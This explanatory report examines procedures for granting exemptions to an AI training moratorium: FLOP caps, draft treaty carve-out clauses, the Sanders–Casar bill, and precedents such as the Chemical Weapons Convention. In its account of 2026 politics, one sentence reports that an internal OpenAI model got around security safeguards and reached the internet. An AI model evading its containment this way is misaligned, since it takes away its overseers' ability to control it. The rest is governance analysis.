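# Procedures for granting and reviewing exemptions to an AI training moratorium

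## What a training moratorium is and why it would have exemptions

A moratorium on AI training is a temporary legal ban on training AI systems above a stated size or capability. An exemption is permission, under the moratorium's own rules, to do a training run that it would otherwise ban. No such moratorium is in force as of December 2026, so there are no exemption applications or decisions to study. Evidence on how a procedure might work comes from draft agreements and bills, from AI rules already in operation, and from older regimes that let a public body permit exceptions to a ban, such as export licensing, the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, and the rules on risky biological research.

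### Training runs and how FLOP measure them

A current AI model consists of numbers, called parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of parameters. A training run sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. Developers usually start with pre-training on a very large body of text, then use fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Each of these stages changes the parameters, so each is a training run. Using a finished model to answer questions, called inference, does not change the parameters and so is not training.

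The usual measure of a run's size is its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: the count of additions and multiplications it takes. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

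An inspector who knows only the hardware can estimate how much computation it could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower speed, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24.

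Those two figures are the thresholds that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed for a treaty led by the United States and China. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Their proposal shows the usual structure of a size-based moratorium:

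- Above 10^24 FLOP, the training cap, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the monitored band, developers may train but need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need neither.

The proposal also prohibits anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100) outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025.

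A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone could download in 2025. A cap at that level would cover many projects not considered frontier AI, creating a long queue for exemptions. A higher cap would shorten the queue but allow more risky training without review.

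FLOP are also an imperfect measure of danger. By the estimate the same proposal relies on, the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall about threefold each year, so a run at the cap three years from now could produce a model as capable as one from a run about 27 times larger today. A ban defined by capability would avoid this problem, but it would make seeking permission in advance harder, because an applicant can calculate the size of a run before it starts but cannot reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

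### What an exemption is not

Suppose a moratorium caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and a university wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24. An exemption would allow that run under stated conditions, while the ban still applied to everyone else. In public debate, people often confuse exemptions with three other things.

The university would not need permission if it could use an existing model or train a new one with 10^21 FLOP, because the moratorium would not apply. Runs in the monitored band are easier to mistake for exempt runs because they do need approval. But that approval is a condition on a lawful activity, so an authority can reasonably start by assuming it will grant it, whereas it starts by assuming it will refuse an exemption.

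Raising the cap to 10^25 would also allow the university's run, along with any other developer's run of that size. That would change the rule itself, so it has to be justified by evidence about all such runs. But an authority that grants fifty similar exemptions has, in practice, more or less raised the cap without the parties' agreement.

Ending the moratorium would remove the need for permission to train. According to Scher and colleagues, ending it might require, among other things, years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). An exemption does not require this, because permitting one training run can be right even when everyone agrees that the reasons for the moratorium still hold.

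### The political position in December 2026

The debate in 2026 has mostly been about slowing frontier AI, with much less support for halting it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of buying time but did not ask for a moratorium.

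Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan relies on outside evaluators working inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible.

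The US government opposes binding international limits on AI. At the United Nations on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing of AI", and less than an hour later President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Roll Call 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). On 29 September, six companies signed the White House's one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which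 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as formalising industry self-regulation, though it leaves room for later laws.

Since then the companies have gone further than the government. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In his second essay, Amodei said Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Neither delay is a moratorium, because a company that postpones its own training run can start it whenever it likes, without anyone's permission.

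In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Two days later, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), summarising an Axios report, said he had suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. These positions are compatible if he thinks such a freeze unlikely. They also suggest that under any moratorium, rival states would have to be able to check each other's compliance, including the exemptions each one grants.

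### The case for exemptions

Advocates of a ban on large training runs admit that it has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first among the drawbacks of their own agreement. In the September essay, Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long moratorium would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Exemptions could recover only some of the lost benefits. Existing models would stay in use and many special-purpose models might fit under the cap, so exemptions would matter only for projects that need a new, large model and can show that it would be harmless.

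Safety research is a more awkward case, because a moratorium is supposed to allow time for it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project (best known for its "AI 2027" scenario), points out that some of this research needs a great deal of computing power. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that current models are a "gold mine" of insight. His argument supports studying existing models. Much of that study involves no training, but researchers often test an idea by fine-tuning a model and watching what changes. If the authority counts the FLOP used to train the original model toward the total, even a few minutes of fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A moratorium with that counting rule and no exemptions would stop a good deal of this safety research.

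Exemptions might also help persuade states to join. A government that fears being left behind may sign more readily if it can request an exemption for a training run that matters to it. There is little support for this, however. Scher and colleagues want to attract states with benefits, but they name only security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions in reserve. An exemption granted to get one state to sign would also be hard to refuse to the next state that asked.

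### The case for having none

One argument against exemptions is that each one gives developers a reason to describe their work so that it fits. An exemption for safety research would be especially easy to game, because a regulator would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research. The company knows far more than the regulator does, and most projects are probably a mixture of both. AI Futures Project considers exemptions to a different rule, which would bar companies from using their newest models to do AI research. The group says that rule would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but advises dropping these exemptions if they make the rule too complex or too easy to game.

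The same reasoning applies to a training ban, but the same group qualifies it there. Its simplest proposal is a full pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers. It would still like to reserve some for safety research if possible, and suggests discouraging misuse by requiring companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its products would then be paying for research that its competitors got free. The group would start with about 5 per cent of a company's computing power, little enough that the damage would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research. An exemption procedure could include both the publication requirement and the cap, although requiring companies to publish methods for building stronger models would conflict with the moratorium's purpose.

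Exemptions also make a moratorium harder to verify. If every training run above the cap is banned, an inspector who finds one has found a violation. If some are permitted, the inspector has to establish that the run matches its permit in data, methods and size, and a rival state has to believe the finding. Permits also give officials discretion to judge the risk of each run, which removes two safeguards of a fixed limit on computing power. AI Futures Project notes that such a limit applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government cannot use it to punish one it dislikes, and that corruption is easier to catch when the rule is clear-cut.

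An authority also cannot fully undo a run. It can order the developer to delete the model, but the developer's staff will still know what worked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture, which today's language models use, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A discovery like that during an exempted run would weaken the cap for everybody.

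The strength of these objections depends on how long the ban lasts. They seem decisive for a ban of a few months, because little is lost by waiting and nobody would have time to build a competent review process. But Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that could last for decades. Over that period, a ban with no exemptions would create growing pressure to raise the cap or leave the treaty, and a narrow, well-policed exemption may well be the smaller risk.

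### The two errors

Any procedure can go wrong by granting a dangerous run or by refusing a harmless one. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed run is dangerous, *D* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is not. Granting the exemption is worth it on average only when *pD* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *D*)

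If the possible harm from a training run is a thousand times the possible benefit, the authority should refuse any run with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Most of the runs it refused would then be harmless, even if the procedure was working as intended.

But nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, and there is no agreement on what level is tolerable. In a worked example, AI Futures Project arrives at a limit of roughly 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, and contrasts this with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US regulators allow for aircraft. Moving the threshold reduces either wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals, but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and for a harmless project a year's delay has the same effect as a year-long refusal. Wrongful refusals harm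 applicants, who know they are affected and can appeal, while wrongful approvals may harm people in other countries who never heard of the application.

A developer first checks whether a general authorisation (advance permission for a whole class of training runs) already covers its project. If none does, it applies for its own licence. Technical reviewers assess the application and advise the deciding authority, which grants or refuses the licence. During the run, the developer files declarations, inspectors check them, and the authority publishes what it can in a register. The exemption expires unless the authority renews it, and the authority can revoke it early. The applicant or another state may contest the decision during this process.

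## What current drafts say about exemptions

The most detailed draft of a training moratorium, a fifteen-article agreement with commentary that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, covers exemptions in two sentences (Article IV, paragraph 4). An earlier version has a similar paragraph. Other proposals rely on an approval process that starts once the ban ends, or on changing the cap for everyone. The treaty drafts are only starting points for negotiation, so a gap may only mean that nobody has worked on the point yet. But a government that wanted a moratorium quickly might well start from one of these texts and copy its gaps.

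### Which runs would need permission

Article IV(1) of the November draft obliges each member state to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training covers any training of a model after its pre-training, and all training of models that existed before the agreement took effect. The post-training cap is lower because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so states cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think states can still prevent heavy modification.

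A separate cap for post-training helps safety researchers, because the post-training run appears to count on its own, without the FLOP used to train the original model. By the usual rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP is enough to fine-tune a model of 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens, which is far more text than most experiments use. A large reinforcement learning project could still reach the cap, because generating the model's own attempts at each task also takes compute.

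The draft uses the higher of two operation counts, one in 16-bit equivalents and one in the format the developer used. This stops developers from getting under the cap by switching to less precise arithmetic.

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP also need approval. Under Article IV(2)(b), one inspector representing the United States and one representing China must be present at the facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. They must check that the training code uses only methods on a list of approved techniques, and the agreement's technical agency can refuse a run if its staff cannot see enough of the data. The draft sets no other test and no deadline.

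### The carve-out clause

Article IV(4) of the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exemptions, which it calls "specific carveouts". It gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and adds other activities "deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the body. An exemption can permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. It can also create a presumption that the body will approve certain runs in the monitored band.

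A carve-out therefore depends on one official's judgement that the activity is safe. The draft does not define "safe", list the evidence an applicant must supply or require the official to consider whether the benefits justify the risk. These omissions may not matter much for a self-driving system, since a model trained only on driving data can do little else. Safety evaluations are harder to judge, because researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to behave badly to see whether their tests detect it. "Medical technology" could mean a program that reads X-rays or a general-purpose model that designs drugs. The draft leaves some other details to annexes that negotiators would write later, but it does not provide for an annex on carve-outs, and the commentary on Article IV does not discuss them.

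The clause also does not settle whether an exemption covers a single run or a whole class of runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement refers to "certain kinds of specialized training runs", such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. This wording suggests that exemptions cover classes of runs and are limited to narrow purposes, but the article itself does not contain that limit.

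Other parts of the agreement restrict what a carve-out could achieve:

- The rule on inspectors applies to all runs above 10^22 FLOP and has no upper limit. Read literally, an exempted run would still need both signatures.
- The list of approved techniques also applies to all runs above 10^22 FLOP. A researcher who wanted to test a new alignment method at scale would have to persuade the technical body to add it to the list, which would open the method to everyone else.
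- Article VIII separately restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A carve-out from the training cap would not lift that restriction.

The clause mentions runs above 10^24 FLOP and runs in the monitored band, but it doesn't address post-training runs that fall inside the band and are still banned by the post-training cap, such as a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The general power to authorise carve-outs is probably broad enough to cover these runs, but the draft should cover them explicitly. Much safety research consists of further training on existing models, so this may be the exemption that researchers need most.

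Under Article II, if a project breaks the limits without the technical body's explicit authorisation, other states are to assume that its aim is superintelligence. The agreement allows states to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. A developer would therefore want precise written permission, because a verbal assurance, or a carve-out for "medical technology" that might not cover its model, would be a poor defence. The draft requires the inspectors' approval to be in writing, but not the carve-out.

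### The Council and the Director-General

Article III puts an Executive Council above the technical body. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can add others. The Council decides by consensus, but any single member can veto a decision of the technical body. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Because a recall needs consensus, neither government could dismiss a Director-General by itself, but either could block every exemption the Director-General supported.

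An exemption stands without a vote unless a Council member vetoes it, which could make routine exemptions quick. But the draft sets no deadline for the veto and does not require reasons, so a government could let a training run begin and then stop it after the developer had spent months and many millions of dollars. Limiting the veto to a few weeks after the technical body's decision would prevent such late vetoes, with a separate power to halt a run if new evidence of danger appeared.

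Each of the two governments would also rule on its main rival's projects. Either might refuse an exemption to hold back a competitor, or agree to it in exchange for one of its own. The threat of retaliation would discourage the worst abuses, but if both retaliated, nobody would get an exemption. Scher and colleagues might not mind that much, since they count the need for consensus as a strength of the agreement because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. Countries outside the Council would have more reason to object. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they get no vote, so an Indian or French developer would depend on two foreign governments for an exemption.

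If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either government can block that approval.

The Director-General's emergency power to lower the cap could suddenly create a need for exemptions. Suppose researchers discover a training method that makes runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the cap to 10^23. Some runs that inspectors had already approved would now be over the cap. The draft does not explain whether their developers would have to stop, could finish, or could apply for an exemption. If one government then refused to extend the change, the same runs would become lawful again a month later. Any such emergency power needs a rule for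 runs already under way, even if the rule is only that they pause until someone reviews them.

### When silence counts as approval

The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has the same caps but gives the decisions to a larger body. All member states would belong to an International Superintelligence Agency. Its Executive Council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region.

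An exemption in this version needs a two-thirds vote of the Council. The draft does not specify whether that means two-thirds of all 15 members, which is ten votes, or two-thirds of those present, which could be as few as seven because ten members make a quorum. Under either reading, no state has a veto, and the Council could approve an exemption over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country seems likely to accept that for something it considered a threat to its survival. The drafters acknowledged that governments might not trust an international body with so much authority, and suggested a treaty between the two countries as an alternative.

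The wording of the safety test also changed. The earlier clause covers other activities "in fashions which are" deemed safe, so the Director-General would consider how a developer does the work. The November clause refers only to activities deemed safe. The older wording is better because training a medical model on reviewed data in an isolated facility is much less risky than training the same model without those precautions.

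The biggest change is to how runs in the monitored band are approved. In the earlier version, a developer's government reports a planned run to the agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, which lawyers call deemed approval. The commentary describes this as requiring "reporting but not approval", although the article lets the agency refuse a run. In the November version, a run cannot start until both inspectors have signed. Neither version allows deemed approval for runs above the cap.

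When the authority falls behind, the default determines whether runs go ahead without review or developers have to wait. Suppose the authority can review 20 runs a month and receives 30. If silence counts as approval and the authority never extends its deadline, ten runs a month go ahead without review. If it has to approve each run, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 applications after a year, when a new applicant would wait about six months. Developers have little reason to want the authority well staffed under the first rule, but under the second they have a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers and for a higher threshold, so that fewer runs need review.

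Requiring approval also lets an official block a training run without formally refusing it. Under the November draft, China could stop an American run in the monitored band by never sending an inspector, and the United States could block Chinese runs the same way. The developer would have no decision to challenge and no stated reasons to respond to.

The earlier draft offers less protection against delay than it seems to. The agency can extend the 30-day deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so an application is deemed approved only if the agency lets the deadline pass without deciding or extending it. A member state's right to appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay is more useful protection. The November draft dropped both that right and the deadline.

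Dropping deemed approval was reasonable. It is hard to defend a rule that lets a possibly dangerous run go ahead, even one below the cap, because an office was short of staff. But the authority can have a deadline without deemed approval. The rules could require a written decision with reasons within a fixed time and, if none arrived, send the case to a more senior official while the run stayed on hold, but neither draft does this.

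### The Sanders–Casar bill

Exemptions differ in the one proposal here that is before a legislature. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and the pause in advanced AI development. The pause would last until the new federal department had both rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

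The summary mentions no waiver or exception during the pause. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. These approvals would not be exemptions, because they would come after the pause ends. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the summary does not give the board a role in individual cases.

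Even so, an exemption procedure could use the same steps: the company files a plan before training, experts give advice, and the department makes a decision. If the department could not reject the plan, and its only binding decision came just before public release, a company could finish training a dangerous model and use it internally before the department could refuse.

The department would not be ready to grant exemptions during the pause, although it is the obvious body to do so. It would first have to hire staff and write its rules, and the summary sets no date for this. If Congress wanted to allow exemptions in the meantime, it would have to give the job to an existing agency. The Commerce Department is one candidate, since it already licenses exports of advanced AI chips.

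The bill also bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. One characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's examples include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Reason article concludes that the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. This follows fairly directly from the sponsors' own description, since Sanders and Casar stated when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

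A ban on traits also makes it hard to ask for permission in time. A developer may not discover that a model can deceive people until it tests the finished model, and by then the developer already possesses a banned system. Researchers who study deception need such models. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that tests its models carefully could produce more evidence against itself than one that barely tests them.

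The usual solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who promptly report a problem and follow instructions. The summary's closest equivalent is the department's duty to supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Removing a capability often takes further training, so the bill presumably has to let developers keep and train some banned systems under supervision. That would amount to an exemption, but the summary gives no procedure for it.

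Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But medical projects could continue only if they fell outside the definition of advanced AI, since the summary describes no way to request permission otherwise. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. If a shorter bill copied the ban on automating AI research, it would need an exception for safety researchers, who increasingly use AI to run experiments.

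### Older proposals with no exemption clause

A cap of 10^24 FLOP goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning the development, possession and use of systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. States would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The proposed treaty has no exemptions. A future international agency could adjust the cap, or lift it altogether given "compelling evidence" that the agency could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

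The treaty has no individual exemptions, which keeps the rule simple. However, a university with a harmless medical model slightly above the cap would have to wait for the agency to raise the limit for everyone. The agency would also research highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, but the treaty leaves open whether it could train such systems itself. If it could, it would hold the only exemption in the world and police its own work.

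Miotti's rules for the regulated band are more useful as a model. A developer in that band has to show that it is following appropriate safeguards, such as information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. These requirements are more specific than anything in the carve-out clauses of 2025, even though those clauses apply to larger and riskier runs.

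In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would need an exemption only if the institutes ordered a pause. The institutes would have to prove that a project was too dangerous, whereas under a moratorium the developer has to prove that it is safe. Evidence is usually poor before a run starts, so who has the burden of proof could decide most cases.

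### The drafts compared

The table covers permission to exceed each cap and the approvals that apply below the cap or after the pause. "Blank" means the draft has no rule on the point. The entries for the Sanders–Casar bill are based on the sponsors' summary and Roll Call's report, so the bill itself may still contain provisions marked "not described".

| Draft and type of run | Decider | Test | Deadline | Duration | Publicity | Appeal by applicant |
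|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, above the cap | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto; both inspectors must also sign | Director-General deems the activity safe; approved techniques only | Blank | Blank | No register; Director-General may publish details to reduce extinction risk | Blank |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored band | US and Chinese inspectors | Approved techniques and access to data; otherwise blank | Blank | Blank | Same as above the cap | Blank |
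| If Anyone Builds It, above the cap | Agency, after a two-thirds Council vote | Director-General deems the activity, and how it is done, safe | Blank | Blank | Agency keeps declared runs confidential unless they violate the treaty | Blank |
| If Anyone Builds It, monitored band | Agency | Access to data; otherwise blank | 30 days, then deemed approval; unlimited extensions | Blank | Same as above the cap | Member states only, against delay |
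| Sanders and Casar, during the pause | No exemption described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Sanders and Casar, after the pause | New federal department | Rules the department would write | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Miotti, above the cap | No exemption | None | None | None | None | None |
| Miotti, regulated band | National governments | Developer shows it follows appropriate safeguards | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

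## Choosing who decides

In the November 2025 draft, a technical body grants exemptions, and the United States or China can veto them. A moratorium could instead leave the decision to national regulators, to a wider group of governments or to a conference of all member states. It could also allow a single international laboratory to do all training above the cap. The choice affects how quickly applicants get an answer, how well the people who decide understand the work, how easily a company or a powerful government can influence the result, and whether other states will accept it.

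### National regulators under international rules

A country's own regulator would probably decide fastest, because the developer is in its territory and the regulator can rely on existing laws and courts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators could eventually approve individual frontier training runs in advance, as they already do for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

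Other countries would need some assurance that the regulator was strict enough. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole countries instead of companies or projects. Certified countries could refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones and ban imports of goods produced using those countries' AI. Because national regulators would deal with the companies, governments would worry less about foreigners learning their developers' secrets.

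This system, which Trager and colleagues designed for minimum safety standards, is less suited to exemptions from a ban. A regulator that rules on its own country's leading developer has reason to be lenient, since the profits and prestige stay at home while a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. Removing a country's certification is also such a severe penalty that other governments might hesitate to use it over one bad decision. If national regulators granted exemptions, other states would need notice of each one before training started and some way to block the training.

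### An international secretariat

An international secretariat would see every application, so it could treat similar cases alike. It could also build up expertise that few national regulators could afford. But it would need more power than the best-known precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and its board can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It also does not license reactors, which national regulators do.

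Secretariats also depend on governments for their leaders and their money. Under the November draft, only members of the Executive Council pay for the technical body's regular budget, so at first the United States and China would provide all of it. Either could pressure the Director-General by paying late. Contributions from every member state would reduce this risk. A single, longer term for the Director-General would also help, because the Director-General would not have to seek reappointment.

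Developers may resist giving an international body their training plans. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to the leading companies' technology.

### A small council of powers

The case for having a council of the leading AI powers decide on exemptions is that a moratorium cannot survive without those countries. If the United States and China have both approved a training run, neither can call it a violation later. Two governments that agree can also act within days.

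A US–Chinese council stops working when the two governments fall out. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026, had a commission of US and Russian officials that decided by consensus. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021, according to Wasil and colleagues. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine. A US–Chinese council could stall in the same way over Taiwan or trade. Nobody could then lawfully exceed the training cap, which is safer than letting projects exceed it without approval, but harmless projects would be blocked too.

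A dispute would be less likely to stop a larger council from making decisions, provided no member had a veto. The IAEA's board has 35 members. It reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms, balanced by region. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for the main AI powers and elect the rest, which would give India or France a chance of a vote.

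### A conference of all parties

A conference where every member state votes has the strongest claim to legitimacy, but it is slow. Miotti's draft treaty provides for a conference at least once a year to review the cap. If exemptions had to go through a yearly meeting, a developer that just missed one would wait almost a year for the next. Most delegates would also be unable to judge a training plan themselves.

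The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deals with this problem by separating technical advice from the political decision. It obliges states to destroy their former weapons plants, but Article V lets a state ask to convert one to peaceful use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The procedure has four steps:

1. The state sends a request and a conversion plan to the Director-General of the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.
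2. Inspectors visit the plant, and the Director-General reports on what the state would have to change.
3. The agency's Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, makes a recommendation.
4. The conference of all member states approves or refuses the request and sets the conditions. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

The convention also requires a converted plant to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary peaceful factory that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors can check this by looking at the equipment. There is no such comparison for an AI model, which, unlike a factory, a developer can copy.

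States declared 97 former weapons plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. They were able to use the exception for conversion while destruction remained the rule. Having one body advise and another decide would also suit AI exemptions. If a technical review board published its advice first, a conference that overruled it would have to do so openly.

The convention also shows how a treaty can correct an exemption rule that turns out to be too narrow. When Libya joined in 2004 and asked to convert its Rabta plant into a pharmaceutical factory, the deadline for conversions had passed. The Executive Council recommended a technical change to the rules, which took effect because no state objected within 90 days.

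### A single international laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one institution in the world should train models above the cap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Member states would create the institution by treaty, ban everyone else from training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, and require cloud-computing companies to block such runs.

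Their main argument is that checking a finished model is too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. Staff at a single secure site could watch each run constantly and stop it at the first sign of danger. The staff would also be free of commercial pressure to release a product before competitors. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then one of the strongest, and try to build equally capable models that it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded.

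Even with no outside applicants, someone would have to decide which training runs the laboratory may do. The proposal mentions an agency to monitor safety practices but does not give it the power to refuse a run. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global cap on computing power, also makes the laboratory responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. The laboratory would then enforce the ban while being the only organisation exempt from it. A separate body should at least approve its training runs.

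Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one laboratory. They say a network of fewer than ten laboratories would help but would be harder to secure. They also consider a "compute bank" that would let outside researchers use computing power remotely under supervision. If those researchers could train models above the cap this way, the laboratory would need a procedure for choosing among them, much like the exemption procedure it was supposed to replace.

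A cap in FLOP applies to specialised AI, such as systems for medical imaging, even though the proposal is meant to leave it unaffected. A university that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a medical model would have to persuade the laboratory to train it.

The laboratory would also have to be acceptable to rival powers. Hausenloy and colleagues want all countries to be able to join and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers to do the most advanced work. They suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, but do not discuss whether the plan is politically feasible. Belfield instead proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, leaving agreements with adversaries until last. This project might be easier to start, but China would probably see it as a rival's AI programme and have little reason to stop its own.

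### How the voting rule changes the result

If several governments share the decision, they also need a voting rule. Under majority rule, an application succeeds if more than half the members support it, and a stricter version requires two-thirds. Under consensus, it succeeds only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. Under the November draft, the technical body's approval stands unless a Council member vetoes it.

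Consensus and a veto over a grant both let one member block an exemption, but only under consensus can a member block it by doing nothing. A government can stall a consensus body by refusing to meet, as Russia did, while a grant subject to veto stands until someone vetoes it.

Vetoes quickly add up. Suppose that each member independently objects to a sound application with probability *p*. The application gets past one member with probability 1 − *p*, and past *n* members with probability:

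(1 − *p*)^*n*

If one objection is enough to block an application, and the members of a two-member council each object independently to 20 per cent of sound applications, the council approves 64 per cent of them. A fifteen-member council under the same rule approves only 46 per cent, even if each member objects to just 5 per cent. To match the smaller council, each of the fifteen would have to object to fewer than 3 per cent.

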